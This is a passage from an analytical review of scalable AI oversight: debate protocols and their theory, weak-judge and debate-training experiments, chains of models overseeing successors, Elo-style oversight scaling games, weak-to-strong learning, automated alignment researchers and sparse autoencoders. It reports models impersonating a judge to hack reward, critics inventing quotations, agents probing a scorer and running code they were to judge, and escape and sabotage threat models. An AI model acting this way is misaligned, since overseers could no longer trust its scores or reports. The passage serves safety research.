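- The honest case is no harder to make than the dishonest one. Bob could choose the right half each time only by knowing the true counts. In the 100-digit version, Bob would need those 10⁵⁰ steps, while Alice could make up a number.

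The theorem gets around the third problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power, which no real AI will have.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how the third condition can fail, after the problem came up in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard pieces. Both sides may then know that the argument contains a flaw without being able to find it.

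*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains this with another example about primes. Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says none of them contains a factor. Bob knows this is false for at least one range but can't tell which. If only one range contains a factor in each round and Bob has to guess for six rounds, his chance of reaching the false step is one in a million.

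The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. The original scaling claim therefore fails for debaters with equal but limited abilities. Making both debaters smarter doesn't necessarily help, because Alice can choose harder pieces for her argument.

### Two answers and what they assume

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which the AI writes out its whole case in advance. The opponent then points to a bad step, and a person checks it. The honest side needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the case is. But in the factoring example, Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor,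 which would take far too long to finish.

The new assumption is that the AI can set out its reasoning in steps that people could verify given enough time. For a large piece of software, this would mean explaining why every part of the code works. The theorem doesn't cover an AI that makes good decisions but can't explain them this way.

Prover-estimator debate, like the original version of debate, examines only a small part of a long argument. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, whereas in the original he had to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until a person judges the last claim, and Alice earns more for exposing larger errors.

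Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten and doesn't know which one it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to one point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw so well that she can't find it herself.

This protocol can also reject honest arguments, because Bob can give low probabilities to many of their subclaims. To guarantee that a true claim can win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed, then

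probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means the argument doesn't depend on any one detail. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, overturning that majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100. Even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof could still contain a wrong step.

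Stability affects usefulness more than safety. If an AI has the right answer but only a fragile argument for it, the protocol rejects the argument. The guarantee against false answers doesn't need stability, though it holds only on average across questions. The guarantee also requires few subclaims per round, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

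An earlier version of this work defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrected the error. An auditor should therefore check both whether a proof's assumptions are realistic and whether anyone has independently verified it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed the "on average" restriction. In its protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when most don't. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so a random pick has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, being wrong about one could reverse the result, so Bob can reject the argument as too fragile.

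A debate over d levels of subclaims catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, about a thousand debates give a good chance of catching it, while checking every branch would take about 9.5 billion checks if each claim had 99 subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and seeing the answers. Better rules alone therefore won't remove the stability requirement, and researchers would also have to change how they model the judge.

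An opponent may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which a single AI proves its work to a verifier. According to Li and colleagues, one of these protocols relies on a special case of the same stability condition.

### When the judge is missing information

Early experiments tested debate by hiding evidence from the judge. In the 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Letting debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

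Khan and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The questions were about a passage that the models could read and the judge couldn't. Debate produced more accurate judgements, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. In consultancy, stronger models made the judge less accurate, because the judge agreed with them more often whether they were right or wrong.

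Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate with weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When the debaters had no extra information, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

These results are compatible. If the judge can't see a passage, an honest debater can supply the relevant sentence from it. But a person overseeing a superhuman AI may have all the evidence and still not understand it. Showing that debate helps judges who lack information is therefore weak evidence that it will keep working as capabilities grow.

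### When the judge is less capable

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer. In their baseline, one model solved the problem and argued for its solution. Their version of debate added a critic, which could agree or disagree. They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right answers and for recognising wrong ones.

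| Task | Debater (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

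In the coding results, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges did less checking once there was a critic. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain these results, since the pair with an 8.5-point gap gained 14 points and the pair with a 13.2-point gap gained nothing.

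Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The theorem depends on many rounds of argument, so these results are good evidence for independent criticism but little evidence about its mechanism. Debate may also work less well across larger gaps. In oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied in 2025, debate did best, with 51.7% success at a fixed gap, but every method got worse as the gap widened.

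### Human judges

People bring their own expectations to a debate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) tested a simple method related to debate on 192 people. Participants talked to a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions, and knew it was usually but not always right. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were false.

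The most encouraging result with human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments before non-expert judges, with no hidden documents. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after consultancy was about 50%.

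The study had 507 participants but, judging from the percentages, only about 92 were in this debate group. The margin of error around 57.6% is therefore about ten points either way, so the result by itself isn't clearly better than guessing. The group also started below 50%, so some of the gain could have come from people changing their answers at random. The result for another group, which read debates before a discussion, is more reassuring because accuracy started at 52.0% and reached 63.0%, although this gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

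AI judges did not benefit consistently. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is a concern for any plan to replace human judges with cheap models.

In an experiment with 369 people, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing how one side argued moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Training could teach debaters to exploit this.

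### Training with debate

Most of these experiments used debate only to judge finished answers. The scaling claim also depends on what models learn when debates determine their reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. Kenton and colleagues kept the correct answers out of training and used them to measure reward hacking.

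In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. The model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and didn't collapse afterwards, compared with peaks of 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain over the baseline, because developers without correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

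But this worked only when Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's statements; they tested limits of up to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate. They think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. The limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake in detail.

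Critics learned to bluff and invent quotations when the judge was weakened by removing its hidden reasoning and keeping its answers short. Adding a rebuttal restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. This extra round helped, unlike in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

In a separate test, a critic rewarded only for convincing the judge of the truth learned slowly. This fits poorly with the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The capability gap was also small, since the judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. In similar work by Wells and colleagues (2026), debate training raised accuracy in mathematics, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

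### A safety case with its assumptions written out

A safety case sets out, with evidence, why people can safely use a system for one particular purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, drafted one for a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Debate training has brought the AI close to the best possible play.
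2. An AI that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim assumes that the AI won't deliberately avoid certain winning strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues call such avoidance exploration hacking and say nobody yet knows how to rule it out. The second claim needs a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and judges who are reliable on the questions that reach them. The fourth restricts where the developer can use the system. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, 10,000 answers will contain about ten errors. That may be tolerable if each error wastes an afternoon of work, but not if any one of them could let the AI escape.

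Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way. Their sketch is still a good model for other programmes, because new evidence can count for or against a specific part of it. The corrected stability theorem strengthens the second claim, while the studies of human bias weaken the assumption about reliable judges. Neither gives much support to the first claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases in general for using safety cases to justify finished systems, whereas safety-critical industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

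### Verdicts on debate

| Evidence | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | With optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE | Held, by proof |
| Theory | An honest debater can always beat an equally capable dishonest one in the original kind of debate | Failed, because of obfuscated arguments |
| Theory | Newer protocols protect honest debaters with limited computing power | Held, by proof, for arguments that the AI can write out in full or make stable |
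| Theory | The questions that matter most for safety have such arguments | Untested |
| Experiments | Debate helps a judge who lacks information that the debaters have | Held within the tested range |
| Experiments | Debate reliably helps a less capable judge who sees all the evidence | Failed, though it helped in three of five model pairs |
| Experiments | Debate training resists reward hacking without limits on the debaters | Failed |
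| Experiments | Debate training with word limits resists reward hacking for longer than an AI judge alone | Held within the tested range, in mathematics with a small capability gap |
| Experiments | Debate lets people oversee AI that is far more capable than they are | Untested |

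## Using each model to oversee the next

In debate, a weak judge directly oversees a much stronger AI. A chain of oversight divides the same capability gap into small steps, with each aligned model helping people align the next, so nobody has to oversee an AI far above their own level. Whether this works depends on how reliable each step is and how many steps it takes.

### Leike's plan

Jan Leike has argued for a chain since 2022, when he was head of alignment at OpenAI. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he wrote that his team wasn't trying to solve every alignment problem, only to align a system that could make more progress on alignment than they could. OpenAI adopted this goal in 2023 and gave itself four years. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike makes the argument in roughly these steps:

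1. People build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and aligned well enough that they trust it more than themselves to do the research.
2. They can check its work, because alignment research is their own field.
3. If people are able to work out how to align a superintelligence, so is this model.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the same route in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argues that building such an automated researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who could build the superintelligence could therefore build the researcher first and use its help. This route might succeed where people alone would fail.

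The plan needs four premises:

- Judging research is easier than producing it.
- Each model can reliably align the next.
- Errors don't build up along the chain.
- Developers have time to finish each link before the next model arrives.

The claim fails if any misaligned model in the chain passes as aligned. A chain that stalls because nobody can align the next model is less dangerous, since developers then at least know they should stop.

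### Is judging easier than producing?

Leike wrote in a 2022 post that judging work is easier than doing it in many fields, including alignment research. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of software bugs. Finding every bug in a large program is hard, but if an AI assistant points to a suspected bug, a person can fairly easily check whether it is real. William Saunders and colleagues worked on this kind of help in 2022 with models that write critiques for human evaluators. Critics also helped some of the weaker judges in the debate experiments.

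The example leaves out the bugs the assistant doesn't mention. Someone who has confirmed ten bugs still doesn't know whether there is an eleventh, and a safety decision often depends on no serious flaw remaining. Leike raised a related problem in the same interview. Human ratings may teach a model to avoid only the mistakes people would find, when developers want it to avoid every mistake it knows about.

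A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier version of Leike's plan, took this further and argued that developers who select research because it looks promising to reviewers also select research that fools reviewers, so judging is no longer the easy part. This happened to the baseline judge in the debate training experiment.

Much depends on the type of work. Carlsmith sorts research into three types:

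- In some work, success is a number, such as how often a model cheats on coding tests.
- Ordinary experimental science needs more interpretation, but people can test an interpretation by making predictions and running further experiments.
- In conceptual research, such as deciding whether a safety case is sound, people can only think and argue.

He is fairly optimistic about judging the first two types, because people have a good record in the experimental sciences. He worries about the third, where experts often disagree for decades. Alignment researchers already disagree about which work in their field is good.

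Judging can be unreliable even in ordinary machine-learning research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

The lack of progress by Leike's team on hard, fuzzy tasks in 2025 is a bigger problem for the chain than for RLHF, because he counts automated alignment research as one of these tasks. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which his team has correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that add reasoning can't help. If he is right, the team may have lacked good test tasks, and the result doesn't show that judging is impossible. But the premise still lacks support on hard, fuzzy tasks, where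 the chain most needs it.

His answer is to make more of the work measurable. Developers can already score some alignment research with automated audits. For other work, they could write a detailed marking scheme, let the models optimise against it, and revise it until it is hard to game. But each revision depends on someone noticing how the models gamed the last version.

### Oversight as a contest

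Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the other premises. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI that tries to get past it, and rate both with the Elo system from chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((AI's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer with the same rating as the model it oversees wins 50% of the time. An overseer rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

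Each model has a general rating, taken from a website where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer, and a separate rating for playing each side of each game. Engels and colleagues expect skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play at all, then rise with general ability, then level off once the model has nothing left to learn. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw. The researchers found this flat-rising-flat pattern in a simple counting game.

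A scaling claim depends partly on which skill plateaus first. Overseers can catch up and stay ahead if the AI's skill at evading oversight levels off before their own skill does, but otherwise further progress eventually helps only the AI.

Engels and colleagues then measured four games that are closer to real oversight, and estimated how often a chain would succeed if the final AI were 400 general points above the first overseer. They assumed the best number of links for each game:

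| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, find the one secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

None of these results is encouraging. Debate's looks far better than the rest, but a judge choosing at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The estimates also get worse as the capability gap between the models widens.

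### Why more links don't always help

The chain calculation is simple when each point of general ability adds one point to either player's game rating. If the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability but their game ratings are equal, the game favours the overseer by 400 points. The overseer would therefore win 91% of the time against an AI of equal general ability.

With one link, the overseer faces the final AI directly and has a 50% chance of winning. With two links, the overseer first faces an AI only 200 general points above it, so it leads by 200 points in the game and wins 76% of the time. That AI then oversees the final AI with the same odds, so the chance of winning both contests is 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%. With four links, each overseer wins 85% of the time, but the chance of winning all four contests is only 52%.

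| Links | Game favours the overseer | Game favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

Adding a link makes each contest easier but gives the overseer one more chance to lose. If the game favours neither side, the overseer starts every contest as the underdog, and dividing the gap only makes things worse. Even when the game overwhelmingly favours the overseer, the best number of links approaches a limit:

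best number of links ≈ general gap × ln 10 ÷ 400

For a 400-point gap, that is about 2.3. In this model, therefore, shrinking the steps is not enough to make a chain safe. Smaller steps help only when overseers have a built-in advantage, and even then only up to a point.

The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Engels and colleagues told the models to misbehave, whereas a truly misaligned model might be more persistent or careful. Role-playing an escape is also very different from carrying one out. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were better at writing working backdoors but no better at hiding them, and many would have been obvious to a person. The chain calculation also assumes that the links are independent and that an AI becomes fully trustworthy once it loses a contest. None of the games involves training a successor or relying on a slightly flawed one.

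Comparing the slopes is more useful. The overseer's skill rose faster than its opponent's in Debate, Mafia and Wargames, but more slowly in Backdoor Code. A developer who plans to have each model oversee the next should find out which pattern its own oversight follows.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A model can also oversee its successor by labelling its training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, including Leike, 2023) tested this at OpenAI. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They hoped the labels would bring out abilities the larger model already had, without teaching it the small model's mistakes.

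They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score that the large model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. The results varied greatly by task:

| Task | PGR with simple training | Effect of adding intermediate models |
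|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, but above 0.4 for some small gaps | Large improvement |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | No improvement |

The last column reports a direct test of a chain in which each model labelled data for the next larger one. The chain helped in chess, where wide gaps had been the problem, but not in predicting preferences, the task closest to RLHF. A different change, rewarding student models for keeping their own confident answers, raised the PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap.

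Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. But Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human mistakes more easily because they will have learned so much about people. The students in their experiment had also been trained on human text about the tasks beforehand, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) later confirmed that the size of the gap can matter, with the PGR falling steadily as the teacher got weaker relative to the student.

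In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 research the problem. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The score of 0.97 is impressive, but it overstates how much of the problem the agents solved. They could submit as many answers as they liked for scoring, so they were partly optimising against the test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding without redesign. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish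 from noise. They tried only a simple version, so a better one might still work.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answers were correct. On coding problems, some ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results, but they could do so partly because they had the correct answers. Nobody will have correct answers for work that people can't judge, so nobody will be able to calculate PGR for it.

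### What automated researchers can do

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) moved from this laboratory problem to ten familiar failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and testing them on a small model. The agents could see their scores on several benchmarks, but not on one that the researchers held back.

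The leading method improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But it does show that agents can search quickly through possible fixes once someone has defined the problem and built a good test.

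Chen and colleagues also tried something close to a real link. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the early version to 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the two models were very close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The early version had already received some alignment training, and people had chosen the ten failures. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the audit score, so the result provides little evidence about failures that the audit misses.

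Open-ended research went much worse. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, given up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of the money unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

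Judging did prove easier than producing here. AI reviewers read the agents' drafts over dozens of rounds, never recommended acceptance, and found many of the faults that the authors later raised. But the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing the research. The chain of oversight therefore also needs a researcher that can act on good criticism.

Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A larger comparison, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), seems more favourable, but its scores are weak evidence about an agent's research because they barely separate accepted papers from rejected ones. It gave 39 papers by the agent Claude Code an average score of 5.45, compared with 5.34 for rejected and 5.59 for accepted human submissions to the ICLR conference.

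### Mistakes that copies share

The most serious objection to the chain is that developers can misjudge the combined evidence for a model's safety, even if no model is plotting against them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, imagine Agent N gathering evidence that Agent N+1 is safe, and Agent N+1 then doing the same for Agent N+2. At each link, someone has to combine the evidence into one judgement. If ten studies suggest that the next model is safe but all assume the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory can make all ten wrong. Treating them as independent would make developers far too confident, even if each study reported its own uncertainty correctly.

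Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI. Copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to share blind spots. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some mistakes may also be too strange for reviewers to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under study that it is being tested.

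A commenter on Leike's post made a similar objection, arguing that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field staffed by copies of one model would lose much of that protection. The commenter added that people can't inspect judgement as a separate stage, because an agent that writes the code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention.

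Leike's post offers partial answers. Developers could let models try many ideas, keep the best findings and have models replicate them repeatedly. They could also train models on examples of good research judgement. Replication is a good defence against luck. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and 26 of these involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score, which repeated tests would expose. Replication is much weaker against a mistaken assumption that the models share, because every copy may run the same flawed experiment and get the same misleading result.

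His better answer is that people can still read the work. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking their agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. This supports the first premise for today's agents on a problem with a clear score. Wen and colleagues also expect that if developers reward only results, agents will produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to keep their work understandable.

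Carlsmith proposes an order of work that would reduce the risk. Developers would first automate experimental research, which people can check fairly well, and use it to improve their methods for judging conceptual research. For instance, they might learn which kinds of AI assistance help people find mistakes. This seems the most promising version of the chain. But the decision to trust the first automated researcher is partly conceptual, as Carlsmith accepts. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do most of that thinking themselves. Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic, because an overconfident decision could release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

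### How long each link can take

Leike warns that there might not be much time to align a superintelligence once AI speeds up AI research. If each model can safely oversee a successor with up to twice its time horizon, as measured by METR, then on the trend reported in November 2026 developers have about 3.6 months to align each model, check it and start using it to oversee the next.

The 60-hour experiment with Sonnet 5 suggests that finding suitable training data could take only a small part of the available time. Testing may take longer. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would be slow, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability. Carlsmith considers running out of time a very serious risk even for developers who already have a good automated researcher, so he thinks the ability to slow down AI development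 remains extremely important.

### Verdicts on the chain

The whole chain remains untested. Burns and colleagues ran several links in a row, but only on narrow tasks, while Chen and colleagues ran one short link between frontier models. The separate premises have fared differently:

| Premise | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | People can check automated research that has a clear score | Held within the tested range, though agents tried to cheat |
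| Judging | Judging stays easier when a model trains against the judge | Failed, with an AI judge in mathematics |
| Judging | People can judge conceptual alignment research by AIs as good as they are | Untested |
| Links | A weak teacher can bring out most of a stronger model's ability on any task | Failed |
| Links | A model can reduce known failures in a slightly stronger one | Held within the tested range, for one short link |
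| Errors | Dividing a gap into more links always makes oversight more reliable | Failed, though it helped in chess |
| Errors | Mistakes don't build up over several generations of frontier models | Untested |
| Time | Developers can finish each link before they need the next | Untested |

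## Interpretability

Each link in a chain of oversight needs some way to tell an aligned model from one that behaves well only when someone is checking. The two may look the same from outside, so interpretability researchers study the computations inside the model. When they say that a method "scales", they can mean any of three things:

- The tool runs: researchers can apply it to a large model at a cost they can afford.
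- The explanations are true: what the tool shows matches what the large model is computing.
- The explanations help: developers who have them catch or fix problems that simpler methods would miss.

An interpretability tool could run on the largest model and label every part of it, but with every label wrong. Even true explanations could be useless if developers could have learned the same things by asking the model a few questions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good case to audit because researchers have tested whether they run on large models, whether their explanations are true, and whether those explanations are useful.

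### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A single number, or neuron, usually doesn't stand for one concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They think the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction. This works because only a few concepts matter at any moment, so they rarely interfere with each other.

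An SAE is a separate, smaller network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It has two halves:

1. The encoder takes an activation x and gives every feature a strength: fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ). Each strength is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with negative results set to zero.
2. The decoder tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

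Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity small:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises total feature strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. (The directions all have length 1.)

Suppose an activation combines three directions at right angles, for "bridge", "San Francisco" and "tourism", each with strength 3. Using three features adds 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 to the second term. A single feature that points in the combined direction rebuilds the activation just as well with a strength of √27, so it adds only about 5.2. Training therefore pushes the SAE toward the single narrow feature if the SAE has room for it. This may be why Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. They suspected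 that the model uses some of these features, but couldn't rule out that the penalty had created them.

The loss has no term for meaning, so people or other AI models label the features afterwards by looking at the texts in which each one is most active.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split the activity of a single-layer model with 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features and studied 4,096 in detail. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret.

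Bricken and colleagues were hopeful about larger models but explained why they might be difficult. An SAE with 100 features for each neuron in a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, and training it might cost more than training the original model. They also acknowledged that they had no systematic way to tell good features from bad ones. Anthropic's public summary, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, was more confident, saying that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". If that was right, larger SAEs and more computing power should have been most of what the field needed.

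Less than eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The loss fell predictably as they used more computing power. One feature was active for both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. The researchers could also change the model's behaviour by altering features. When they set a feature for AI assistants to a large negative value, the model answered "Who are you?" by saying it was a person.

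The larger SAEs had a growing share of dead features, which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Features in the SAE | Dead features | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

In the last scaling step, making the sparse autoencoder (SAE) eight times larger gave only about four times as many working features. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had, so they concluded that the field needed far more efficient methods.

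They also doubted that a lower loss meant better explanations, because the loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, not whether the features match the model's own concepts. They described some of the remaining problems as fundamental and said these would need new research. The obstacles in 2024 were therefore scientific as well as practical, contrary to the 2023 summary.

### Are the features real?

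Nobody has a verified list of a real model's concepts, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 directions they chose themselves. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others, as in real models. The researchers gave four leading SAE designs the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

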